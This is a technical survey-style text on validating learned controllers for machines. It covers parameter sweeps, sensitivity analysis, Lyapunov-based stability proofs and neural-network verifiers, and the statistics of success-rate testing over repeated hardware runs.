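A search can stop at a bad combination that is not the worst one, so it helps to combine it with other methods. Weiser used a grid first, then a search, then random sampling. The search found flights that broke three of the six limits. The load on the aircraft reached 2.39 g against a limit of 2 g, and the aircraft flew too fast in one case and too slowly in another. Weiser then simulated 3,000 random flights for each of the three worst sets of aerodynamic constants and 3,000 more with nominal constants. None of these flights was worse than what the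 search had found.

The flights with nominal constants never broke either airspeed limit, so varying only the weather and flight conditions would have missed both violations. However, the constants stayed fixed within each batch, so the random flights support the search's choice of gusts, speeds and altitudes but hardly test whether another set of constants would have been worse.

An optimiser can also measure how far the ranges could grow before the controller fails. In *Robust Control Design for Uncertain Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, Kenny, Crespo and colleagues expand a box around the nominal plant until it touches the nearest failing plant. No finite random sample can establish the size of this box, because a failing plant may lie between the samples. The optimiser can overestimate it too if it misses the nearest failure. The distance is worth knowing because a controller may perform well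 even when it is close to failure. On their pendulum, a small parameter change could take a controller from meeting all five requirements directly to instability.

### The powertrain study

Yonezawa and colleagues tested three powertrain controllers from their work on residual control in several of these ways. The controllers have to make a car body follow a target movement without vibrating, despite backlash in the drivetrain. The first is a conventional H2 controller, related to LQG, which they designed on a linear nominal model without backlash. The second is a neural network trained with domain randomisation, and the third adds a learned correction to the H2 controller.

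The researchers varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the width of the backlash by ±50%, both in training and in the tests. They also varied two target levels, so a corner sweep had 2⁸ = 256 combinations. They trained each learned controller with five seeds. The table gives the mean tracking error, with the standard deviation in brackets for the two sweeps.

| Tracking error (lower is better) | No control | H2 | Randomised network | Combination |
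|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 2.694 | 0.589 | 0.979 | 0.796 |
| 100 random plants | 2.033 (1.209) | 0.646 (0.500) | 0.950 (0.339) | 0.700 (0.313) |
| 256 corners | 3.600 (1.711) | 1.670 (1.311) | 1.478 (0.663) | 1.091 (0.410) |
| Test bench, 5 mm backlash | 0.739 | 0.263 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Test bench, 7.5 mm backlash | 1.119 | 0.369 | 0.546 | 0.361 |

The H2 controller is best on the nominal model, as expected, since it was designed for that model. It also has the lowest mean error over the random plants. But at the corners it is the worst of the three, and the combination is best.

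This was already partly visible in the random sample, where the H2 controller's standard deviation is more than three quarters of its mean. Since the error cannot be negative, a minority of runs probably had very large errors. They are not apparent from the mean because the H2 controller did so well on the rest. The learned controllers' standard deviation is smaller, even though it also includes differences between the five trained networks.

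The corner tests are harder partly because the target movements are more extreme, which raises the error even without control. Dividing each controller's error by the error without control roughly removes this effect. From the random plants to the corners, this relative error falls from 34% to 30% for the combination and from 47% to 41% for the randomised network, but rises from 32% to 46% for the H2 controller. The ranking therefore changes because the H2 controller's performance deteriorates.

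Even among the corners, the better controller varies. With light masses and wide backlash, the H2 controller had an error of 3.376, compared with 1.186 for the combination. At the opposite corner, with heavy masses and narrow backlash, the H2 controller was slightly better, at 1.489 against 1.647. A tester who tried only the second corner would have concluded that the learned correction did not help.

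Yonezawa and colleagues do not report the largest error over the 256 corners or set a limit that a controller has to meet. Readers can therefore use the results to rank the controllers, but not to judge whether any is good enough. All the test plants also lie within the training range.

On the test bench, the combination again performed best and the randomised network worst. The combination beat the H2 controller by 11% with the nominal backlash but by only 2% with the wider one. The 2% difference could be due to chance, because the published results do not include the variation between repeated runs of the H2 controller. The H2 controller's lead over the randomised network is much clearer, since its error was about a third lower in both tests.

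This is the opposite of how those two controllers ranked at the corners. Yonezawa and colleagues attribute the weaker hardware results to effects missing from the simulator, possibly extra actuator friction and nonlinear springs. The randomised network stopped short of its target, which is consistent with friction, while the H2 controller has an integral term that removes such an error. But the same ranking would also be expected if the bench plant were near the middle of the ranges. The researchers deliberately changed only the backlash, and they expected damping to be the main other difference from the model. The bench was therefore probably far from the corners where the H2 controller did badly, and its results do not contradict the corner sweep.

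### Finding out which parameters matter

The two corners that Yonezawa and colleagues describe in detail differ in all six physical constants, so they cannot show which one harms the H2 controller. This is a question for sensitivity analysis. Saltelli and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the result varies. Sensitivity analysis divides that variation among its causes. A standard measure is the first-order index of a parameter φᵢ:

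Sᵢ = Var(E[J | φᵢ]) / Var(J)

E is the average over all the other parameters while φᵢ stays fixed. The index is the share of the variance in J that would disappear, on average, if one knew φᵢ exactly.

The first-order index depends heavily on what J measures. For the motor and amplifier, if J is the total gain, each parameter has an index of 0.50, and together they explain almost all the variance. If J only records whether the controller passed, each index drops to 0.16, and the remaining 68% of the variance comes from the interaction between the two parameters. A tester who looked only at these first-order indices would underrate both parameters. The total-effect index, which also includes a parameter's interactions, is 0.84 for each.

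These indices can take thousands of runs to estimate. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes two other families of methods. Screening methods roughly rank the parameters without measuring their interactions precisely, and metamodel methods replace the simulator with a simpler approximation. The results of all these methods depend on the chosen ranges, so a parameter can look unimportant merely because its range is too narrow.

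A parameter with a high index is worth measuring more carefully, and one with a negligible total effect can stay at its nominal value in later sweeps. Sometimes it is better to change how people use the machine. In Weiser's random flights, the load on the aircraft had practically the same distribution for all four sets of aerodynamic constants. Gusts and flight conditions caused the violations, so Weiser considered further tuning unlikely to help and recommended stricter limits on the gusts in which the aircraft may fly. In Forssell and Hydén's tests, an error of up to 0.04 in the measured Mach number had the largest influence, although their smaller test had left it out.

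### What no sweep can show

Every plant in a sweep follows the simulator's equations, and Kenny and colleagues show how much can depend on those equations. Their plant is a pendulum on a cart, with a movable weight on the pendulum. Its two uncertain parameters are the weight's position and the motor's strength. They tuned one controller on a linear model and another on the full nonlinear equations, then estimated each one's probability of violating at least one of five requirements.

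| Probability of failure | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Controller tuned on the linear model | 0.00000015 | 0.50 |
| Controller tuned on the nonlinear model | 0.40 | 0.044 |

Both columns used the same ranges, distributions and types of requirement. Someone who tested the first controller only on the linear model would have expected about one plant in 6.5 million to fail, while the nonlinear model predicts that half would fail.

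Kenny and colleagues also ran the second controller on hardware. With the weight 16.5 cm from the pivot, well inside the predicted safe region, the cart followed its target well. At 20 cm, outside that region, it oscillated unacceptably, as the nonlinear model had predicted. Even at 16.5 cm, the motion differed slightly from the simulation because the model left out damping, flexing in the drive rack, and cable drag.

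*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that even with correct equations, the real machine may lie outside the chosen ranges. Once a bench test reveals an effect such as the powertrain's suspected actuator friction, the tester can add it to the simulator as another parameter and repeat the sweep.

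## What a stability proof covers

A stability proof covers every plant in the uncertainty set, including combinations of constants too rare for random sampling to find. It shows that some measure of the error must keep shrinking, whatever values the constants take within their ranges. A simulation sweep always leaves untested plants between the ones it simulates.

### Lyapunov functions

A stability proof usually uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state of the closed loop. V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every motion. Suppose this holds throughout a bounded region where V is below some level c. A motion that starts in the region can't leave, because V would have to rise, and it approaches the target because V keeps decreasing. The region therefore lies within the region of attraction.

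The plant with a limited motor from the section on saturation is a convenient example. It obeys dx/dt = a·x + u, where u = −2x limited to between −1 and 1, and a can lie anywhere from 1 to 1.2. With V = x²,

dV/dt = 2x · (a·x + u)

When x is within 0.5 of zero, this equals 2(a − 2)·x², which is negative for every a below 2. Further out it equals 2|x|·(a·|x| − 1), which is negative when |x| is below 1/a. For a from 1 to 1.2, 1/a is at least 0.833, so V decreases for every non-zero x within 0.833 of the target. This holds for all time, even if a changes within that range during the run.

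The same Lyapunov function V has to work for every plant in the set, and finding one is usually the hard part. Failing to find one does not show that the loop is unstable.

### Bounds on the network's nonlinearity

A network with a single neuron, u = −tanh(2x), behaves much like the limited controller. Its slope at zero is −2 and its output never exceeds 1. A practical network combines many such curves, and the algebra soon becomes unmanageable. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replace each curve with bounds. If v stays between −v̄ and v̄, tanh(v) lies between the lines α·v and v, where α = tanh(v̄)/v̄. They write this as a quadratic constraint:

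(tanh(v) − α·v) · (v − tanh(v)) ≥ 0

In the example, the constraint gives dV/dt ≤ 2(a − 2α)·x², which is negative for every a up to 1.2 if α is above 0.6. α meets this condition for |x| up to 0.756. Without a limit on v, α would be zero and the proof would fail, even though the loop is stable near the target. The method therefore requires assuming a range for v and then confirming that the motion stays within it.

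For a full network, Yin and his coauthors assume a range for the inputs to the first layer and calculate the resulting ranges for the later layers. An optimiser then searches for a matrix P such that V = xᵀPx decreases for all neuron outputs that satisfy the constraints. A further condition keeps the region V ≤ 1 inside the assumed range. They treat uncertainty in the plant, such as a delay, saturation or neglected dynamics, the same way, as a block whose inputs and outputs satisfy a known constraint.

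The two examples are a pendulum, with two state variables, and the steering of a car at 28 m/s, with four. Each network has two layers of 32 neurons. The steering proof holds when the actuator distorts the command by up to 10% at any frequency. That covers any constant gain factor from 0.9 to 1.1, which is a narrow range compared with common gain margins, but also small lags combined with changes in gain.

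The bounds lose accuracy because they treat each neuron separately. For example, with u = −2·tanh(2x) + 2·tanh(x) and a = 1.2, the loop returns to zero from any x within 0.50 of zero, but the constraints prove this only up to 0.44. They allow tanh(2x) to take its lowest permitted value while tanh(x) takes its highest, which never happens at the same x. Extra constraints can recover some of the loss. In the steering example, bounds on the neurons' slopes nearly doubled the volume of the certified region.

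### Automated verification

V can also be a neural network, trained together with the controller. Training tests only sampled states, so a separate program has to check the rest. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one such program works. For a loop that moves from state x to f(x, π(x)) at each step, the condition is

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) > 0

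The verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on F over a box of states. If the bound is positive, every state in the box passes. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the check on each part. It processes tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

The one-neuron loop is simple enough to check this way by hand. For positive x, V decreases if a·x is less than tanh(2x). For x between 0.1 and 0.7 and any a up to 1.2, a·x is at most 0.84 and tanh(2x) is at least 0.20, so these bounds don't show whether V decreases. But if the interval is split at 0.16, 0.25, 0.38, 0.53 and 0.65, the upper bound on a·x is below the lower bound on tanh(2x) on each of the six pieces, so V decreases across the whole interval.

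The pieces have to become ever smaller near zero, because both sides of the comparison vanish there. Verifiers therefore usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. The proof then shows at most that the state comes close to the target and stays close, so it does not rule out a small permanent oscillation.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give the most complete account of how long such a check takes. They allow for a bounded disturbance and use networks whose curvature has a known limit, which tightens the bounds on each box. The times below are for checking that V decreases, where V has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and the check runs on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

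| Simulated plant | State variables | Disturbance allowed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.1 N·m of torque, plus slight friction | 0.7 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | about 0.02 N of friction | 13 s |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.003 m/s² of sideways acceleration | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | 0.025 N of vertical force | 9.5 h |

dReal, an older solver, had not finished the cart and pole after four hours. α,β-CROWN checked the pendulum in about 4 seconds but returned invalid numbers or an error on the other plants. The size of V also matters. With three hidden layers instead of one, the cart and pole took 78 seconds.

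None of these tests varied the plant's constants over a range, but Wei and colleagues describe how to do so. If the equations are linear in the uncertain constants, checking the corners of their ranges is enough. Otherwise, each constant adds a dimension to the boxes, which increases computing time much as another state variable would.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) reports average times of 73 to 359 seconds for training and verification combined, depending on the plant and the type of V. The controllers have 177 parameters, and both plants have two state variables and no uncertainty. For the pendulum, a network designed to have well-shaped level sets gave the largest certified region, on average 2.5 times the size of the region for a quadratic V. For a vehicle following a circular path,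 the quadratic V gave more than twice the certified area of any network when the check extended beyond the training region.

### Limiting the learned part's authority

If a network is too large to verify, the designer can use residual control, in which the network adds a limited correction to a conventional controller, as Yonezawa and colleagues do for their powertrain. The proof treats this correction as an unknown disturbance no larger than its limit ū, so it does not depend on the network's size or structure.

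Let X be the combined state of the plant and the conventional controller. Because their loop is stable on the nominal model, a standard matrix equation supplies a V = XᵀPX that decreases when nothing disturbs the loop. With disturbances,

dV/dt ≤ −s·|X|² + 2b·|X|

where s is a positive constant that comes with P. The number b adds up the largest possible effects of outside inputs, the learned correction and the model error. V decreases whenever |X| is above 2b/s, so the state approaches a region of computable size and can't leave once inside. The correction's contribution to that size is proportional to ū.

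Suppose the designer of the one-state example assumes a = 1, but the real plant has a = 1.2. The command is u = −2x + r, where r is a learned correction of at most 0.1. As long as |x| is at most 0.45, the motor stays within its limit and

dx/dt = −x + r + 0.2x

The last term is the model error, which is at most 0.09 in this region. The state therefore moves towards zero whenever |x| exceeds 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, whatever the network does. The true limit is 0.125, which the calculation overestimates because it treats the model error as unrelated to x.

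The result depends on the bound on the model error. If the real plant has a = 3, the error is 2x, or up to 0.9 in the same region, and the computed limit becomes 1.0. This is outside the region where the calculation is valid, so the calculation proves nothing. The loop is in fact unstable, but a designer who still believed that the error was at most 0.09 would calculate a limit of 0.19.

Yonezawa and colleagues argue that their bound holds because the drivetrain's stiffness and the gap's width limit the backlash force, and because the constants stay within their training ranges. They state that this holds "on the operating region", so the computed region must lie inside the operating region, whose numerical size they do not give. The model error can also depend on the correction. If the motor is 20% stronger than modelled, the error includes 20% of whatever the network commands.

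### What a proof adds to testing, and what it leaves out

A stability proof covers the extreme combinations that random sampling rarely draws. It also rules out slow instabilities, like the one on Doyle's plant, that a short run would miss.

A stability proof for a set of plants doesn't cover plants outside that set, and if the bound defining the set is wrong, the real plant may be outside it. This is a particular risk when the model comes from data. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) involves proving stability for a quadcopter whose dynamics are a neural network fitted to the usual equations. Without a bound on the fitting error, the proof applies to the fitted network and not to the quadcopter. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), which also identifies the dynamics before verifying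 a controller, cites earlier work that used error bounds to connect proofs about a fitted model to the real system.

A set estimated from measurements contains the true plant only with some probability. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, makes this explicit for models with a finite number of states and unknown transition probabilities. If the set contains the true system with 95% confidence, a guarantee proved for the whole set also has 95% confidence. When several transitions depend on the same few parameters, the paper uses that dependence to obtain tighter sets from the same data.

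These proofs also don't cover implementation faults. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify a model that approximates a pendulum's continuous motion in steps of 0.05 seconds, using the simplest numerical method. Wei and colleagues assume continuous control, but a real computer updates its command at intervals. Both proofs also assume the controller receives the exact state. Sensor errors, a late command or a wrong unit in the code could invalidate them.

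A stable loop can also perform badly. It may overshoot or take minutes to settle even when all of these proofs hold. Some methods certify performance too. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) presents one that can prove a limit on how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances.

The theorem of Han and colleagues, whose paper's title includes the phrase "robust stability guarantee", requires V to decrease on average over the states that the controller visits, and their algorithm estimates this from samples. V could therefore increase in a rarely visited state without the training data revealing it.

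### Are the certified sets large enough to be useful?

The main argument for proofs is that no finite number of tests can cover every state and plant, and in safety-critical uses the rare exception may be the one that matters. Critics can answer that the certified sets are too small to include a real machine. The figures from Wei and colleagues partly support this objection. The arm's 0.025 N is the weight of about 2.5 grams, less than almost anything a robot arm would pick up. The cart's friction of 0.02 N is tiny beside the 5.4 N per metre per second on Xu and Tran's cart. The researchers chose these disturbances, however, and the method may tolerate larger ones. The certified region for the cart and pole was also small, filling only about 5% of the box of states considered, though the region for an LQR controller filled just 0.2%.

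Loose bounds make the problem worse. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) acknowledges that quadratic constraints make the calculation manageable "at the expense of introducing conservatism". Junnarkar and colleagues therefore use them only for the unknown part of the plant, and check the network and the known physics directly with α,β-CROWN. In two simulated examples, this certified regions up to 78 times as large as those certified by a method that used quadratic constraints throughout. They also trained their controllers to enlarge the certified region, so tighter bounds may not account for the whole gain.

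Scaling to larger systems is a harder problem. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a system with eight state variables took almost 70 times as long as one with six, and they call very high-dimensional systems a fundamental challenge. Because exact checks scale poorly to large state spaces and deeper networks, *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proposes bounds that take less computation, together with a proof that neighbouring motions converge.

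If a proof attempt fails because the verifier finds a state at which V increases, Ledesma Martin and Pauli add that state to the training data and try again. Testers can also start a simulation from that state. It doesn't prove that the controller is unstable, since another V might work.

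## What fifty runs can and cannot show

Most learned controllers have no stability proof, and even a valid proof depends on a model of the plant. For other evidence, an engineer runs the finished controller n times, scores each run as a success or a failure, and uses the fraction of successes to estimate p, the probability that a run succeeds. Fifty runs is more than most robotics tests on hardware use. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at 20 to 30.

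### Fifty successes in fifty

Suppose all fifty runs succeed. If the runs are independent, a controller with success rate p has a chance of pⁿ of producing n successes in a row. The usual convention rejects any value of p for which this chance is below 0.05. The smallest value that survives is

p_min = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50 this is 0.942, so fifty successes in fifty runs support a success rate of at least 94.2%, with 95% confidence. The 95% means that, whatever the true p is, a tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it too high in at most 5% of test series.

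Fifty runs without a failure give little information about how far the true rate is above the bound. A controller that fails once in every 50 runs on average has a 36% chance of completing fifty runs without a failure, and one that fails once in every 100 has a 61% chance.

The required number of runs grows quickly as the failure rate to be demonstrated gets smaller. If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

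| Success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Runs if none fails | Runs if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose between the two columns before starting. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees a failure and then extends the series to 473 has had two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The zero-failure test also often rejects good controllers. One with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

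Fifty runs can refute a high success rate more easily than they can confirm it. A controller that succeeds 99% of the time would fail three or more of fifty runs only 1.4% of the time. Three failures are therefore good evidence against a claimed 99% success rate, but even fifty successes would not establish it.

All of this assumes the scores are right. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports tests of neural networks that control two-armed robots. A second group of people rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 hardware runs, and the success scores differed in 2.3% of cases. At that rate, 299 runs would contain about seven wrong scores, while a controller with a 99% success rate would fail only about three times.

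### When some runs fail

With n runs and a success rate of p, the observed fraction p̂ has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson interval consists of every p for which the observed fraction lies within z = 1.96 of these standard deviations. Solving for p gives its two ends:

(2n·p̂ + z² ± z·√(4n·p̂·(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

For 45 successes in 50 runs, p̂ is 0.9 and z² is 3.84. The numerator is 93.84 ± 9.16 and the denominator is 107.68, so the interval runs from 79% to 96%.

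| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

The last interval is about a third as wide as the one for 45 of 50, but it takes ten times as many runs. The interval for 50 of 50 starts at 93% instead of 94.2% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the earlier bound puts the whole 5% at one end.

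A simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is still common but fails when the observed success rate is near 100%, where it matters most for validation. For 10 successes in 10 runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, and for 49 in 50, it gives an upper limit of 102%.

Toyota Research Institute instead uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. After fifty successes in fifty runs, the method gives a 95% probability that the success rate is above 94.3%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

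*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of learned control for robot hands, calculates how many runs are needed to estimate a success rate to a given precision. When the true rate is near 50%, where the interval is widest, a margin of ±20 percentage points requires 21 runs, ±10 points requires 93, and ±5 points requires 381. The survey therefore recommends about 100 hardware runs for each success rate that a paper reports.

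### What has to be independent

The formulas require each run to be an independent draw from the conditions the claim covers. Once the success rate is known, the result of one run must not help predict the result of the next. Repeating a deterministic simulation from the same start is the extreme violation, because all fifty runs have the same outcome and provide no more evidence than one.

Hardware runs can depend on each other in ways that are hard to see. A motor that warms up during the session affects all the later runs. A valve may start each run wherever friction left it after the last one. Randomizing the starting conditions, fully resetting the machine between runs and spreading the runs over several days all reduce this dependence. If the engineer adjusts the controller after run 20, the first 20 runs tested a different controller from the later ones.

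*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes a towel-folding test with fifty runs of each controller, ten from each of five starting positions of the towel. This is a sound design for testing a claim about those five positions. But if the position largely decides the outcome, the evidence for a claim about towels in general is closer to five runs than to fifty.

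Abuelsamen points out that the support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects are tested, however often the robot handles each one. The survey suggests 20 objects with five runs each for a first look, and about 93 objects for a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

### Seeds against runs

Fifty runs of one trained controller on one machine cannot show how a retrained controller would perform, or how the same controller would perform on another machine. Suppose a team trains five controllers with different seeds and runs each ten times, with 45 successes overall. If every controller failed once, the five performed alike. If four never failed and the fifth failed five times, one training in five produced a controller that failed half its runs. The total is the same, but a team about to retrain its controller would draw different conclusions from the two results.

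The correlation ρ between two runs of the same trained controller measures this clustering. It is 0 if all trained controllers have the same success rate, and 1 if each one either always succeeds or always fails. If half the trainings produce a controller that succeeds 85% of the time and the other half produce one that succeeds 15% of the time, ρ is about 0.5.

Let σ² be the variance of one run's score, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The sum of m independent scores has a variance of mσ². If the m runs share a seed, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ², so the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)·ρ. A total of n runs therefore carries as much information about the training method as

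n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent runs. For five seeds with ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, this is 50/5.5, or about nine. With 45 successes, the Wilson interval for 50 runs goes from 79% to 96%. Using nine runs in the formula widens it to between 58% and 98%.

| Seeds and runs per seed | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs, ρ = 0.1 | Equivalent independent runs, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
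| 1 × 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 × 10 | 50 | 26 | 9.1 |
| 10 × 5 | 50 | 36 | 17 |
| 25 × 2 | 50 | 45 | 33 |
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 × 200 | 1,000 | 48 | 10 |

With ρ = 0.5, raising the number of runs per seed from 10 to 200 adds the equivalent of less than one independent run. The only remedy is to use more seeds. The same formula applies to machines, with ρ replaced by the correlation between runs on the same machine.

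The formula requires ρ, which the tester rarely knows. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of it, and one seed gives none, so the first row of the table is hypothetical. The tester also can't estimate ρ from the data if every run succeeds. The cautious choice is then to assume ρ = 1 and count seeds rather than runs. If five trainings produce five working controllers, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of trainings succeed, since 0.05^(1/5) is 0.55.

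In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed. When they averaged the results in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that comparisons based on a handful of training runs could be misleading, and urged researchers to report intervals across training runs instead of single averages.

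*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used the 50 × 1 design. It trained three reinforcement-learning algorithms 50 times each on a simulated industrial process and ran every finished controller for one episode of 200 steps. For two of the algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, some trainings solved the task, while others got stuck on a very poor solution. One failed TD3 controller drove the output to 100 when the target was 70. A team that trained TD3 once and ran that controller fifty times would probably have seen only one of these outcomes, and would have considered the algorithm either reliable or useless.

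Toyota Research Institute lists the missing training variation as a limitation of its own results. Its paper writes the success rate of a training method as

p(success | data) = ∫ p(success | w) · p(w | data) dw

where w stands for the network's weights. The first factor is the success rate of one trained network, and the second describes how likely training is to produce that network. The published intervals cover only the first. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, a network succeeded in 33.5% of 200 runs, and in 89 of them the robot never left its starting position. Two hundred runs establish that this network has a problem. They cannot show whether retraining it with another seed would have produced the same one.

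### How to divide fifty runs

How the runs should be divided depends on whether the claim is meant to generalise over starting conditions, trainings or machines. Whichever it is, the runs should include as many different ones as the budget allows.

| Claim | Trained controllers | Machines | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This controller works on this machine | 1 | 1 | 50, each from a new random start |
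| This controller works on machines of this type | 1 | 25 | 2 per machine |
| This training method works for this machine | 25 | 1 | 2 per controller |
| This training method works for machines of this type | 25 | 25, one for each controller | 2 per pair |
| Controller A is better than controller B on this machine | 2 | 1 | 25 starts, each used once with A and once with B |

For a fixed total number of runs, testing each machine or controller twice gives somewhat less precision than testing each once, but it allows an estimate of ρ. With a single run each, a failure could be due to a bad controller or to bad luck in that run. If training takes many more resources than running, fewer trainings with more runs each may be the only practical design, and the equivalent number of independent runs shows how much precision is lost.

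Few teams have 25 machines. With five machines and ten runs on each, it is most honest to report each machine's results separately. Even if all five perform perfectly, the count alone supports only a claim that at least 55% of machines would do so, and only if the five are a random sample of production. Five units from one batch may share quirks. A claim about a whole product line therefore also needs other evidence, such as a parameter sweep over measured manufacturing tolerances.

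If the user cares about the average success rate over a known mix of operating conditions, the tester can draw each run's conditions from that mix and pool the results. If the controller has to work in every condition, the tester has to count successes separately for each one. Splitting fifty runs evenly between hot and cold weather leaves 25 for each, and 25 successes in 25 runs support a success rate of at least 89%. With ten conditions and five runs in each, a perfect score supports a success rate of only at least 55% in each condition.

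A pooled success rate also depends on how hard the chosen conditions are. Toyota Research Institute made its tasks difficult, aiming for success rates around 50%, because differences between controllers are easiest to see at that level. The institute warns in its paper that the absolute rates would change with the range of starting conditions. Validation, by contrast, requires testing under the conditions of actual use, even if most controllers succeed in them.

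### Comparing two controllers

Suppose controller A succeeds in 45 of 50 runs and controller B in 40 of 50. The observed difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −4 to +24 points, so B could be better. If both had a true success rate of 85%, their success counts over fifty runs each would differ by five or more about one time in five. A tester would need about 200 runs of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 90% and 80%.

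Comparing the two separate intervals by eye is not a reliable test. Toyota Research Institute's paper warns that intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a difference. With 45 and 36 successes in fifty, for example, the intervals are 79% to 96% and 58% to 83%, but a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.02. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the controllers were equally good, and testers usually require it to be below 0.05.)

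Pairing makes a comparison more efficient by running both controllers from each starting condition. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only the starts where one controller succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't show which controller is better.

If A succeeds on 45 starts and B on 40, the p-value depends on how many starts both controllers failed on. If A failed only on starts where B also failed, they disagree on five starts and A wins all five. The chance of equal controllers producing a five-to-zero split in either direction is 2 · (1/2)⁵ = 0.06, just above the usual threshold. If they never failed on the same start, A wins ten disagreements and B wins five, and the p-value is 0.30. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only the two totals.

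The number of pairs needed depends on the true difference δ and on the share of starts d on which the controllers disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, Abuelsamen gives

n = (1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − δ²))² / δ²

Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70% takes 37 pairs if the disagreement rate d is 0.2, 57 if it is 0.3 and 96 if it is 0.5. The survey recommends 57 pairs but notes that published work does not report d, on which this number depends. Each pair takes two runs, so 57 pairs take 114 runs, compared with 186 for two unpaired series. Fifty runs make 25 pairs, enough to detect a difference of about 30 points if d is 0.3.

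The order of runs and the operator's expectations can also bias a comparison. Toyota Research Institute ran its controllers in blocks, each with one starting condition, which an operator restored before every run by matching the scene to an overlaid photograph. The controllers ran in random order within each block to keep changes in lighting from favouring one of them, and the operator did not know which one was running.

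Comparing many controllers raises the chance that the winner was merely lucky. If ten controllers all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 50 runs, the best of them will score about 44 out of 50 on average. This is another form of optimisation bias, caused by luck in the test runs rather than simulator error. The simple remedy is to run the winner again and report only the new runs. The best of Gu and colleagues' 50 TD3 controllers had a reward of −204.92, but it was chosen on the basis of one episode per controller, so it would probably score somewhat lower in new episodes.

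To limit false findings, Toyota Research Institute uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of comparisons. Five controllers make ten pairs, so each comparison has to meet a threshold of 0.5%, which takes more runs. The method of Badithela and colleagues avoids some of these extra runs. Once it has decided one comparison, it passes that comparison's share of the 5% to those still open, and it tends to assign the next runs to the comparisons they are most likely to settle. The tester can use simulation results to set the initial shares. If the simulator is wrong, the ranking takes more runs, but the limit on false findings still holds. In their experiments, the method needed up to 50% fewer hardware runs than other rigorous methods.

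### Stopping when the result looks good

A fixed-sample interval assumes that the results did not influence the number of runs. Suppose a tester wants ten successes in a row and, after each failure, finds something to blame, such as a loose cable, and restarts the count. A controller with a true success rate of 70% has a 2.8% chance of succeeding in its first ten runs, but a 33% chance of succeeding ten times in a row somewhere in fifty runs. The report would then show 10 out of 10 and an interval starting at 72%, above the true rate.

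The same problem affects comparisons between controllers. A tester who applies a 5% test after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good controllers. With ten batches, the chance is about 19%. Snyder and colleagues simulated pairs of equally good controllers and applied Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed number of runs, after each new result. The false-positive rate exceeded the 5% limit.

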